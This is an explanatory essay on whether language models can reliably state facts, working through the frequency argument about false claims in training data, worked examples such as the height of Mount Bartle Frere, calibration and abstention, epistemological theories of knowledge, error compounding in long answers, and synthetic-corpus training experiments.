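# Can Language Models Reliably State True Facts? The Argument from Majority and Minority Claims in Training Data

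## The frequency argument and how a language model assigns probabilities

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, called the corpus. People use the model, among other things, to look up facts such as the dose of a drug or the capital of a country. The corpus contains both right and wrong answers to such questions. According to the frequency argument, the model must therefore repeat the wrong answers at about the rate they appear in the corpus, so it can never be a reliable source of facts.

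Much of the argument turns on what a model's probabilities are and where they come from.

### From text to probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any stretch of text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Token prediction exercise 2* (2026), a USC classroom handout, has students type "The most important thing about education is" and look at a ranked list of the ten most likely next words, several of which would make a reasonable sentence.

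A decoding rule turns the model's probability distribution into text by picking one token, adding it to the input and running the model again. Under plain random sampling, the rule picks a token with probability 0.3 three times in ten on average. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before the rule picks a token, and at temperature zero the rule always picks the most likely one.

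Since the model works token by token, the probability of a whole answer is a product. For an answer made of tokens w₁, w₂, … after a question x:

p(answer | x) = p(w₁ | x) · p(w₂ | x, w₁) · p(w₃ | x, w₁, w₂) · …

A language model assigns probabilities to exact strings, but different strings can express the same claim, as "1,611 metres" and "1611 m" do. The probability of a claim is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it. Wagner and Abend (2026) note in *Express Your Doubts* that grouping strings by claim quickly gets awkward, since it is unclear where a string like "probably heads" belongs. The difficulty is small for short factual answers.

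### Why the training loss is lowest at the claim share

The probabilities come first from pretraining. The training program gives the model a piece of the corpus and computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is small when that probability is high, large when it is low, and infinite when it is zero. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss.

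Now suppose that many texts in the corpus pose the same question in the same context, and that 90% of them give answer A and 10% give answer B. The model puts probability q on A and 1 − q on B. Its average loss is

L(q) = −(0.9 ln q + 0.1 ln(1 − q)).

The slope of this curve is −0.9/q + 0.1/(1 − q), which is zero when 0.9(1 − q) = 0.1q, or q = 0.9. The curve bends upward everywhere, so this is the minimum, where the loss is about 0.325. A model that splits its probability evenly has a loss of 0.693. A model with q = 0.999 has almost the same loss, 0.692, because its loss on each text that gives B is 6.9. Pretraining therefore penalises the model heavily for giving A a probability near 1, even if A is true.

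The result does not depend on there being two answers. Write pᵢ for the claim share of answer i, the fraction of the relevant texts that give it, and qᵢ for the model's probability. Then

−Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ = H(p) + KL(p‖q),

where H(p), the entropy of the claim shares, is the same whatever the model does, and KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The best possible model is therefore one that assigns each answer its claim share, which is frequency matching. Older language models matched frequencies by construction. *Analyzing and Improving Statistical Language Models for Speech Recognition* describes the recipe: count how often a word occurs, count how often a given second word follows it, and divide.

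Two qualifications matter later. The first is that the phrase "in the same context" limits the derivation to a claim's share in similar texts, which can be very different from its share in the whole corpus. Suppose 80 of 100 texts are reference works that all give answer A, and the other 20 are forum posts, ten giving A and ten giving B. A's share of the corpus is 90%. But if the model can tell a reference work from a forum post by the surrounding words, the loss is lowest when it gives A probability 1 in reference works and 0.5 in forum posts. The ideal model never assigns A a probability of 0.9.

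The derivation also locates a minimum without showing that a real network reaches it. A neural network uses the same parameters for every context, whereas a table of counts treats each context separately. The probabilities the network gives two conflicting answers may therefore depend on which answer fits better with everything else it has learned.

### The argument in five steps

With this in hand, the frequency argument runs as follows.

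1. The corpus contains false claims. On many questions most of the texts give the true answer and a minority give a false one.
2. Training makes the learned distribution match the claim shares.
3. The model's answers are random draws from that distribution.
4. So the model asserts each minority falsehood at about its claim share.
5. No repair removes this. Further training, another decoding rule, retrieved documents or outside checks may hide the problem on some questions, but they leave it in place.

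Hence a language model is not a reliable source of facts and cannot become one.

Step 4 follows from the first three premises by arithmetic, so the dispute is over those premises. Hardly anyone would contest premise 1.

Testing premise 2 requires experiments in which researchers know each claim's share of the corpus because they built the corpus themselves. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports such experiments. In its main training sets, each problem occurs exactly twice, once with a correct solution and once with a corrupted one, so a model that matched these frequencies would score exactly 0.500. Any consistent departure from that score would count against the premise. So would evidence that models have an internal signal that distinguishes true claims from merely common ones, provided the signal affects their output.

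Premise 3 has two weak points. One is the decoding rule, since developers need not sample at random. The other is post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In one common form, developers collect instructions paired with good responses and continue training on those. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but Wagner and Abend observe that developers choose these responses for helpfulness, so their distribution need not resemble that of the pretraining corpus. In another form, a scoring model built from human ratings grades whole outputs, and training raises the probability of outputs with high grades. With that objective alone, the optimum is to put all the probability on the single best-scoring response. In practice, developers counteract this by adding a penalty for differing too much from the pretrained model. For an assistant, then, premise 3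 amounts to the claim that post-training leaves the original shares roughly intact, which researchers can settle by measuring models before and after that stage.

The fifth premise is the most ambitious because it covers every possible repair. A single repair that works on some class of questions refutes it for that class. The best support for the premise would be a theorem, and related theorems exist. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala prove a lower bound on how often a certain type of model produces falsehoods about facts whose truth the training data cannot settle. Whether such a bound also applies when nine texts out of ten give the right answer is a separate question.

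### The popular version

Few people state the argument in steps. The education writer Hargadon (2026), in *Truth and AI*, gives a version typical of public debate. He writes that truth is not one of a language model's objectives, and that it affects the output only to the degree that true statements are also common and consistent in the training data. People who catch a source lying discount everything else it tells them, but a model keeps no record of which sources have lied. He says it "aggregates by frequency", so a prolific liar gains influence with every repetition.

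The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes the same idea in *How to ensure AI tells you the truth*, which summarises a proposal by the Oxford researchers Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell. They call language models incidental truth-tellers, whose outputs are often right because reliable information is frequent in the training data. Freiberger (2025) gives an example in *Talking about truth with ChatGPT*. If enough texts name Sydney as the capital of Australia, a model might repeat the mistake, or might give the right answer, Canberra, with too little confidence. She adds that the example is simplified and that any decent model gets capitals right.

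These writers conflate two complaints, one about falsehoods that outnumber the truth and one about falsehoods in the minority. Hargadon is mostly worried about the first. He grants that the model is reliable on settled questions, where the correct answer is also the most frequent. This contradicts the strict frequency argument, which predicts a small but steady rate of errors on those questions. If the decoding rule always takes the likeliest answer, a frequency-matching model will never assert the minority falsehood but will always assert the majority one, so a reply that answers one complaint can make the other worse.

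### The height of Mount Bartle Frere

Mount Bartle Frere is the highest mountain in Queensland, Australia. According to Hiking the World's *Hiking Mount Bartle Frere* (2022), a survey in July 2016 revised its official height from 1,622 metres to 1,611.2, but many websites kept the old figure. Geoscience Australia's national list, *Highest Mountains*, gives 1,611. Queensland's tourism site still gave 1,622 in 2026, on its page *Mt. Bartle Frere*. The mountain's height is an example of premise 1, because the question has one right answer and a well-established wrong one.

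In early 2025, the blog post *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground* examined how language models handled the conflict, using the prompt "The height of Mount Bartle Frere, in metres, is". GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, already an old model, began its answer with the tokens "1" and ",", so the next token determined which of the two heights it gave. It assigned a probability of 75.29% to "611", 23.68% to "622", and 0.13% to the next candidate, "613". The newer GPT-4o assigned 99.3% to the correct height, 1,611, and 0.7% to the outdated one, 1,622. When the blogger asked GPT-4o the question 500 times at temperature 1, it answered 1,611 in 494 cases and 1,622 in the other 6.

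At 0.7%, the expected number of wrong answers in 500 is three or four, and chance could easily account for six. The answers followed the token probabilities, and the model occasionally gave the outdated height, so premise 3 describes what happened for this model at this setting.

The probabilities give much less evidence about premise 2. OpenAI does not disclose what is in its corpora, and nobody has counted how many training texts gave each height, so there is no claim share to compare with 23.68% or 0.7%. The wrong height was over thirty times as probable in one model as in the other, and it would be surprising if the balance of the training texts had shifted that far between them. Model size or post-training could account for some of the gap, but the example cannot separate these causes.

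The post's oddest result came from adding the sentence "There is $1,622 in my bank account" to the prompt. GPT-4o then put 67.9% on the wrong height and 32.1% on the right one. The irrelevant sentence multiplied the odds of the wrong answer over the right one by about 300, and even a rule that always picks the most likely token would have given the wrong answer. The blogger's explanation is that the sentence could change the answer because both heights already had some probability, whereas a bank balance of $100,000 would not have led the model to give the mountain's height as 100,000 metres.

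A defender of frequency matching can accept this result. Texts that have already given the figure 1,622 probably repeat it more often than other texts state it, so its share in that context is higher. But then the rate of falsehood varies with the wording of a question, and the corpus doesn't set a single rate for each question. A user can't know which wordings make a false answer more likely.

Other models from the same period made errors in other contexts. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did not make the error when the bank balance was mentioned, and even described 1,622 as an older figure, but it gave 1,622 when asked for a table of Australian states with their areas and highest elevations. OpenAI's o1, which generates intermediate reasoning before answering, sometimes gave 1,622 as the officially recognised height and mentioned 1,611 as a variant.

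All of these models are now old, and their exact percentages are only of historical interest, but newer models still produce both heights. *LLMpedia* (2026) describes an encyclopedia that language models wrote entirely from memory, with about a million articles by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. It has two entries for this mountain. *Mount Bartle Frere* gives the height as 1,622 metres, and *Bartle Frere* gives it as 1,611.

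The entry with the correct height also credits the first European ascent to a Malcolm Fraser. Christie Palmerston made that climb in 1886. Probably no text in the corpus names Fraser. If none does, the error has a claim share of zero, and the frequency argument does not cover it. Models do make such errors, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that they would make some even after training on a corpus with no mistakes.

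### What texts say, what a good answerer says, and what is likely to be true

The phrase "the model's probability for an answer" can refer to three different things, and the frequency argument uses it in different senses without distinguishing them. Wagner and Abend, computer scientists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, separate the three. In plain terms, they are a text distribution (how often texts give each answer), an answer distribution (how often a good answerer would give it) and a truth distribution (how likely it is to be true).

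Their example is a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Texts about coin tosses may mention heads more often than that, perhaps 70% of the time, because writers like the word. Someone who wants to predict the next toss correctly as often as possible should say heads every time. That strategy is right for 60% of tosses, while saying heads at random 60% of the time is right for only 52%. So the text distribution puts 70% on heads, the answer distribution 100% and the truth distribution 60%. All three are correct, because the first describes how often texts mention heads, the second gives the best guess for the next toss, and the third describes how often the coin lands heads.

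The distribution of statements in text differs from the distribution of events in the world because people do not write down everything they see, and they report some things disproportionately often. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. The two distributions would match only if the corpus consisted of faithful reports of events, in proportion to how often the events occur.

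For a settled fact such as a surveyed height, the truth distribution and the answer distribution both put nearly all their probability on one answer, while the text distribution is divided. Wagner and Abend illustrate this with a 2022 survey in which roughly 80% of American adults thought the Earth was round, 10% thought it was flat and 10% were unsure. A model that sampled its answers in those proportions would confidently tell about one user in ten that the Earth is flat. A better response would say that most people believe the Earth is round, that the scientific evidence supports them, and that a minority disagrees. A model with access to that evidence has no reason to give a flat Earth a 10% chance of being true just because 10% of people believe in it.

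Premise 2 is about the text distribution, Premise 3 is about which answers the model gives, and the verdict of unreliability is about truth. These steps connect only if a model that has learned the text distribution must also answer from it, which is less obvious than it looks, even before any post-training. Wagner and Abend compare two prompts. After the words "The keys to the cabinet" alone, the probability of "are" should be close to its frequency in the corpus. If the prompt instead asks which word is most likely to follow those words, the probability of "are" should be close to 1, provided "are" is the most frequent continuation, because people who answer such questions try to get them right. A model that matched text frequencies perfectly would reproduce their answers. Its answer to a question about a mountain would then depend on whether surveyors or travel sites usually answer questions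 worded like the user's.

Their position paper draws a conceptual distinction. It shows that a model could depart from the text distribution when it answers questions, but not how far any particular model has done so. The distinction does guard against the natural mistake of reading a model's stated certainty as the share of training texts that agree with its answer. Freiberger first read it this way when she asked ChatGPT for the capital of Equatorial Guinea and it answered Malabo with 99% certainty. She took this to mean that about 99% of the relevant training texts had said Malabo. ChatGPT denied it, which is weak evidence, since a model's account of its own workings may be wrong. It explained the missing 1% by saying that the country is moving its capital to Ciudad de la Paz and might already have done so, which is a reason about the world that a count of texts would not have supplied.

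## What it would mean for a model to be reliable

The frequency argument ends with the verdict that a language model cannot become a reliable source of facts. Whether this follows depends on what "reliable" means, and people use the word for at least four different demands:

- Infallibility: the model never states a falsehood.
- A low error rate: the model states falsehoods less often than some limit, such as once in a thousand answers.
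- Selective reliability: the model may decline a question, but when it does answer, the answer is true.
- Reliability on a class of questions: the model gets, say, capital cities right, whatever it does elsewhere.

No model that samples its answers can be infallible. The last step of the computation turns scores into probabilities with a formula that never returns exactly zero, so every string of tokens, including every false sentence, has some chance of appearing. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge this but add that hallucinations will be rare if their probability is small. They also ask readers not to conclude from their paper that hallucination is inevitable. A model that gave a billion answers a day and stated one falsehood per trillion answers would be wrong about once every three years, and few people would call it unreliable.

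The frequency argument threatens the weaker demands because it predicts how often a model will be wrong. If a false minority claim has a claim share of 10%, the model will give a wrong answer one time in ten, which is too often for most purposes. But the predicted error rate varies by question. If only one text in a million is wrong, the argument predicts one wrong answer in a million, and a class of such questions would satisfy almost any limit on errors. So even if all its premises about training and sampling held, the argument would only show that models are unreliable on matters that texts often get wrong.

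### Right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Coverage is the share that it answers at all; on the rest it abstains, for example by saying "I don't know". The error rate among answers given is the share of those answers that are wrong, with abstentions left out.

| | Guessing model | Abstaining model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 57 |
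| Wrong answers | 30 | 3 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 57% |
| Coverage | 100% | 60% |
| Error rate among answers given | 30% | 5% |
| Stated confidence in each answer | 70% | 99% |

The guessing model has higher accuracy and coverage, but the abstaining model makes fewer errors. Someone solving a crossword should prefer the guessing model for its 13 extra right answers, because they can check each answer against the grid, but a nurse looking up a dose should prefer the abstaining model. Real models can differ in the same way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares two models, and the one with slightly more right answers gave almost three times as many wrong ones. Any claim of selective reliability has to include coverage, because a model that declines every question makes no errors.

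Calibration ranks the two models differently again. A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are true, and likewise at every other level. The guesser is perfectly calibrated. The abstaining model is overconfident, since it states 99% confidence and is right 95% of the time. So the better calibrated model gives ten times as many wrong answers. Kalai and Vempala mention a more extreme case, a weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day. These forecasts are calibrated but don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

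Calibration becomes useful once confidence varies with the question. Suppose a calibrated model is 95% confident on 60 of the questions and 32.5% confident on the other 40. If it answers everything, it gets 57 + 13 = 70 right, like the guesser. If it answers only when its confidence is above 90%, it gets 57 right and 3 wrong and declines 40, like the abstaining model. The model's knowledge is the same in both cases, and the developer chooses between the two results by setting the threshold. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* adds that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. A small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows a little has to estimate how far to trust its answer.

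A model that matches the frequency of claims in its training text can still be badly calibrated to the truth, which complicates the frequency argument. Kalai and Vempala define calibration for text generators by comparing the model's probabilities with how often claims occur in natural text. In their idealised setting that text contains no falsehoods, but real text does. Suppose that on many questions 90% of texts give the true answer and the model's probabilities match that share. The model is then calibrated to the text, but the answers it rates at 90% are always true and the ones it rates at 10% are never true.

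### A model that is right because its sources are

These measures leave out how a model arrives at correct answers. Philosophers have long argued over whether a good record is enough for knowledge, and their theories can be applied to a model that is right 99% of the time because 99% of its sources are. The theories concern beliefs, and it is contested whether language models have any, so the belief considered here is the user's. For example, a user asks a model for the height of Mount Bartle Frere, reads 1,611 metres and believes it.

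Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, from 1979, is the most favorable to her. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that yields mostly true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) places the required share well above one half, though it need not reach 1, and leaves the exact figure vague, so a record of 99% should be enough.

A process can be described in many ways, and it is hard to say which description to use when judging its reliability. Philosophers call this the generality problem. The user's belief about the mountain's height came from asking a language model, but also from asking one about a mountain, and from asking one about a mountain whose official height has changed. Each description has a different error rate, and the last probably has by far the highest. Claims that a model is reliable on a class of questions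 have the same problem, because a single question belongs to many classes.

Adler (2005), in *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio*, argues that a high share of truths is not enough, however one describes the process. In his example, exactly one in every thousand of a factory's widgets is known to be defective. Smith plays video games and stamps every widget "OK", so he is right 999 times in 1,000. Jones tests each widget with a detector and errs three times in 1,000. When the two disagree, Smith is right about three times in four. Adler still argues that only Jones can know that the widget in front of her is sound, because Smith would have stamped it "OK" whatever its condition.

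Adler modelled the example on the lottery problem. Someone who holds one ticket in a huge, fair lottery has excellent statistical grounds for believing that it will lose. But most philosophers hold that she doesn't know this until she hears the result.

The 99% model differs from Smith, despite an initial resemblance, because its answer derives from texts about this particular mountain, whereas his stamp has no connection with the particular widget. If the surveyors had measured 1,615 metres, most of the texts would give that figure, and the model would nearly always give it too. This is roughly the sensitivity test that Robert Nozick defended in 1981, under which a belief is sensitive if the person would not hold it if it were false. The user's belief comes close to passing this test, while Smith's fails it.

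Ernest Sosa proposed safety as a replacement in 1999. A belief is safe if it is true in all nearby situations in which the person holds it. The user's belief meets this definition too easily, because the mountain has the same height in every nearby situation. Zhao (2026), in *Solving the Lottery Problem*, describes a wider version that many defenders of safety prefer. It requires that the same method could not easily have produced a false belief about the same subject. A sampled answer fails this version because a different random draw, with nothing else changed, would have led the user to believe 1,622, just as a losing lottery ticket would have won if a few balls had fallen differently.

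Always choosing the most likely token would remove the randomness of sampling, but a model could still give wrong answers when the prompt changes slightly. In the bank balance experiment, adding one irrelevant sentence made the wrong height the most likely answer.

Neither sensitivity nor safety has general support. Most epistemologists reject sensitivity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, largely because it has odd consequences. For example, it allows that a man could know he has hands without knowing that he is not the handless victim of a deceiving demon. Zhao gives a counterexample to safety in which Jimmy believes, from the odds alone, that his lottery ticket will lose. Unknown to him, the lottery company has run out of money and plans to declare an unsold ticket the winner. Jimmy could not easily have been wrong, but he still doesn't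 seem to know that his ticket will lose.

Zhao favours explanationism, the view that knowing something means believing it because it is true. This explains why a newspaper's report of a lottery draw can give knowledge even if misprints are as common as winning tickets. The draw explains the report, and the report explains the reader's belief. A model's answer resembles the newspaper's report when a survey explains the texts and the texts explain the answer. It resembles the belief, based only on the odds, that a lottery ticket has lost when the model guesses a birthday that no text mentions and happens to be right. The same model could give both answers with equal confidence, and both could be true, but only the first would give the user knowledge. A true claim that texts repeat for reasons unrelated to its truth, perhaps because it makes a good story, is harder to classify.

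Whether a user is justified in trusting a model also depends on what she knows about it. Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence of his power, and judged that Norman's beliefs are unjustified. Someone who trusts an untested model is in a similar position. Publishing the model's test results would improve her position by giving her evidence of its reliability, even if the model stayed the same.

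### Indifference to truth and second-hand knowledge

Hicks, Humphries and Slater make another complaint in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They argue that ChatGPT is bullshitting, rather than lying or hallucinating, when it produces falsehoods. The term comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In the definition reproduced in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a liar misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, while a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to and may not care whether he is right. Hicks and his co-authors think the word fits because the programs cannot be concerned with truth, and their designers made them to produce text that merely looks like it could be true.

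Calling a model's output bullshit in Frankfurt's sense does not tell us how often the model is wrong, because bullshit need not be false. A thermometer can be reliable without caring about the temperature, and the philosopher David Armstrong used a reliable thermometer as his model of knowledge in 1973. Fred Dretske made a similar point about animals: if a frog inherits a perfectly reliable way of forming beliefs, it is hard to say what it would gain from also having a justification for them. Frankfurt's definition is also hard to apply to a program, because his bullshitter tries to deceive people about what he is doing, and a program without intentions cannot try to do anything. The charge might then apply to the company that sells the program.

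*ChatGPT is not bullshit*, a reply for general readers in Times Higher Education, describes teachers who accept that chatbots hallucinate and make logical errors. These teachers use chatbots in their courses and train students to question the output.

The indifference view is more convincing where common claims are false, as when texts keep repeating an outdated figure. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models then repeat the common claim or state the true one, and calling their output "bullshit" does not settle the question.

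Human testimony is a closer comparison than a thermometer. Hardly anyone who tells a friend the height of a mountain has measured it. Sanford Goldberg argues that if a speaker's grounds fall just short of justifying her belief, a listener's belief based on her testimony is also unjustified, however carefully he listened. On this view, getting facts second-hand is not a defect unique to language models, and both people and models depend on the quality of their chain of sources. But a person who has settled on 1,611 can often say where she read it and will give the same figure tomorrow, whereas a model that samples its answers may give a different one.

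### Long answers

So far each answer has contained one claim, but a long biography may contain a hundred. If each claim is false with probability e, independently of the others, then the probability that all n claims are true is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% and 100 claims, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For the whole biography to be true 95% of the time, the error rate per claim would have to fall to about one in 2,000.

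Requiring every claim to be true is a strict standard for a long text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) defines success with a tolerance, so an output can differ slightly from the reference answer and still be acceptable. In the biography, the chance of at most one false claim is 74%, and the chance of at most two is 92%.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, explained his well-known version of this argument, which is about tokens, in a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He argued that every token has some probability of taking the text outside the set of reasonable answers. If these errors are independent, the chance of staying within that set shrinks exponentially with the length of the text. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption".

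Fridman asked LeCun whether a model's answers would return to the truth because the truth is well represented in the training data. LeCun said no. He thought further training could cover perhaps 80% of what people ask, but that there are far too many possible prompts to cover the rest. His argument would therefore apply even to a model trained only on true texts.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but notes that it assumes the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. At an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of a correct text halves about every 70 tokens, or every few sentences. Models write coherent texts many pages long, so the formula cannot be right at that rate.

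The formula assumes that errors are independent, and the result can be very different when they aren't. Suppose that every claim is true in 99 biographies out of 100, but in the other one the model confuses two people and every claim is false. The average error rate is still 1% per claim, but 99% of the biographies are entirely true, compared with the 37% given by the formula.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the assumption of a uniform rate. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context, and they propose

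P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where k is the number of key tokens, such as those that state a fact, and e_non, the error rate of the others, approaches zero as context builds up. For 1,000 tokens with 90 key ones, a 1% error rate on the key tokens and none elsewhere gives about 40%. The uniform formula gives 0.004%. They also suppose that k grows more slowly than the text, because even a book rests on a limited number of decisions. They acknowledge that nobody has measured all these quantities together on one test. The supposition is plausible for a novel or a proof, but much less so for an encyclopedia, where almost every sentence adds a fact that the model can get wrong.

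Dependence between errors can also reduce reliability. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which earlier errors stay in the input and make later ones more likely. For example, a biography that begins with the wrong person continues with that person's schools. If this effect raises the error rate by 1% of its current value at each step, an initial rate of 1% grows to about 2.7% by the hundredth step. This is a rough approximation that was not fitted to data.

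The remaining assumption is that errors are permanent. Miranda proposes testing an alternative in which a model that has gone wrong has some chance of recovering at each step, for instance because a proof checker rejects the bad step and the model tries again. With a 1% chance per step of going wrong and a 10% chance per step of recovering, the probability of being on track levels off near 91%, however long the text.

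Sampling several answers and taking the most common one is another form of correction. Arbuzov and colleagues report that it raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They attribute the gain to the fact that reasoning errors vary between attempts. Gaps in knowledge persist across attempts, so a model that has learned the wrong birthplace will probably give it in most of the samples, and it will be selected as the final answer.

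## Does training reproduce the shares of true and false claims?

Premise 2 of the frequency argument is that the learned distribution matches the shares of true and false claims in the training data. A real network has limited size and training time, so it might learn a different distribution. Researchers can test this by training models from scratch on a corpus they wrote themselves.

### Problems solved once correctly and once wrongly

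Konstantin Krestnikov's *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* applies this method to contradictory answers. His main corpora contain 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each with one correct and one wrong worked solution. A typical problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which gives 2x + 15.

In one version of the corpus, the errors are random. The wrong solution to this problem might end in 2x + 11, and the wrong solution to the next might contain an unrelated error. In another version, every wrong solution to a given type of problem follows the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, which gives 2x + 5 here. In both versions, correct and wrong solutions are equally common and look alike.

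After training, Krestnikov computes the probability the model gives to the correct solution and to every wrong solution that his error generator could have written for that problem. With random errors there are about 12 of these on average. The measure is the correct solution's share of the total:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ))

A model that only matches the frequencies in its training data would score exactly 50%, no matter how many forms the error can take. A higher score means that training has led the model to favour correct solutions more than their frequency alone would predict.

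### Why comparing pairs overstates the preference for truth

Earlier research usually compared the correct solution with a single wrong one and counted how often the correct one was more probable. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong, but not which of 12 possible errors goes with which problem. It assigns a probability of 50% to the correct solution and about 4% to each wrong one. The correct solution is then more probable in every comparison, although the model has only matched the frequencies of correct and wrong solutions in its training data.

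This effect is large. In Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter model, the correct solution wins 87.4% of such pairs. Its share of the probability is 77.6% against the one error that the corpus contains, but only 59.0% against all possible errors. Comparing the correct solution with only one error therefore makes an advantage of 9 percentage points look like 28 or 37.

Krestnikov found the problem in his own work. The first version of his paper relied on an experiment in which he added a second false rule and chose between the two at random for each problem. The correct solution then won 79% of pairs, up from 47%, and he took this as evidence that models resist falsehoods they cannot predict. He later measured the correct solution's share of the probability on the same models and found it was 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two. He withdrew the claim because the second rule had only split the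 false probability between two answers.

### Random errors and one false rule

The table gives the correct solution's share for each model size, averaged over four training runs. Frequency matching would give 50% in every cell.

| Parameters | Random errors | One false rule | One false rule, solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
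| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

When the errors are random, the largest model gives the correct solution 59.0% of the time. A model of the same size trained on a second corpus, made with a different problem generator, scored 59.4%. So premise 2 is off here, but only modestly. Among the solutions that Krestnikov scored, a user sampling from the first model would get a wrong one 41 times in 100 instead of 50.

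The low figures for the smaller models don't show a preference for error, because a model that is bad at mathematics also gives probability to wrong answers that appear nowhere in the corpus. Krestnikov estimated how much probability is lost this way by training models on a related corpus with no errors. The correct solution should then get 100% of the probability, but it got 99.7% in the largest model and only 64.1% in the smallest. This loss could hide a slight preference for truth in the small models.

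With one false rule, the correct solution has no advantage at any model size. Its figures are slightly below 50%, mainly because the false solutions are about half a character shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. When both solutions have the same length, the largest model gives the correct one 49.3%, which is very close to frequency matching.

One exception came from a separate experiment, in which a false rule added a fixed amount to the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct. Against this rule, the correct solution scored 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this, so it remains unclear which false rules a model will learn as readily as the truth.

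### When wrong solutions outnumber correct ones

Krestnikov also trained the 86-million-parameter model on corpora with two or four random errors for each correct solution.

| Random errors per correct solution | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share under frequency matching | 50.0% | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| Measured share | 56.3% | 44.9% | 36.1% |
| Measured share, solutions of equal length | 57.3% | 40.9% | 31.4% |

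The value for one error is below the earlier 59.0% because this test uses a looser selection of problems. The correct solution keeps its advantage as the number of errors grows. With four errors per correct solution, frequency matching would make the odds 4 to 1 against the correct one. The measured odds are a little under 2 to 1, so the wrong solutions together still hold almost two thirds of the probability. Krestnikov concludes only that the preference for the correct solution does not shrink, and two training runs per mixture would hardly support a stronger conclusion.

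A consistent false rule has a much stronger effect when it is in the majority. When it produced 60% of the solutions in a corpus, the model gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of pairs. At 70% and 80%, the figures were 85% and 90%. The rule allows only one wrong solution per problem, so these comparisons do not have the flaw described above. But they come from the smallest model, and they measure how often the false solution got the higher probability, not how much probability it got. A model that gave the false solution a probability of exactly 60% every time would rank it higher in every pair. So the 72% doesn't mean that the model exaggerates the majority. Its probabilities vary from problem to problem and are usually higher for the more common rule.

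The frequency argument is mostly about mixtures in which nine texts out of ten are right, but none of these mixtures has that share. The share measurements stop at equal numbers of true and false texts. As a rough guess, suppose the advantage of 59 to 41 multiplied the odds by the same factor at other shares. Odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the truth would become about 13 to 1, and the model would give the wrong answer 7% of the time instead of 10%. If the errors followed one consistent rule, the rate would still be 10%. Either rate would be unacceptable to someone looking up a drug dose.

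### What causes the preference

Krestnikov's title refers to compression. A program that predicts text well can also compress it, so training a language model resembles searching for a short description of the corpus. That description can cover all the correct solutions with one rule, but it needs a separate entry for each random error. If a model saved capacity this way, truth would have an advantage over random errors but not over a false rule that is just as short. The results in the main table roughly fit this pattern.

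If the idea is right, a false rule should also do worse the more information it takes to store. Krestnikov tested this with a rule that adds an amount from a fixed list to the product, and varied the list from 1 entry to 64. The correct solution's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, as predicted, when it was compared with only the one error in the corpus, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when it was compared with all the errors the rule could have produced. The apparent rise came from models that had not learned which entry applied and had spread their probability over the list. He withdrew the claim that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false rule, and now calls compression a motivation rather than a demonstrated mechanism. He also withdrew two smaller claims, that models favour consistent errors over the truth and that this preference for truth appears at every model size.

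Predictability fits his results better. In later experiments, with models of up to 3.08 billion parameters, he kept the same set of possible errors but changed the method for choosing among them. When the choice was random, the largest model gave the correct solution 56.6% of the time. When the choice depended on one digit visible in the problem, so that the model could learn to anticipate the error, the share fell to 43.7%. The model may have been less sure of its arithmetic rather than preferring the false answers. In a 474-million-parameter model with a similar drop, the correct solution was still almost twice as probable as the error determined by the digit, and much of the remaining probability was on other wrong answers.

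### How far the mathematics experiments carry over

Krestnikov worked alone with models far smaller than the ones people use, and he makes no claims about production models. The 59.0% also comes from problems that were in the training data. On new problems, a model of the same size scored 45.5%. Scores rose clearly above 50% only in models with at least 418 million parameters, which also had a newer design. A model of the older design with 413 million parameters scored 51.2%, which is too close to 50% to be conclusive. Krestnikov has released his code and data, so others can repeat the runs.

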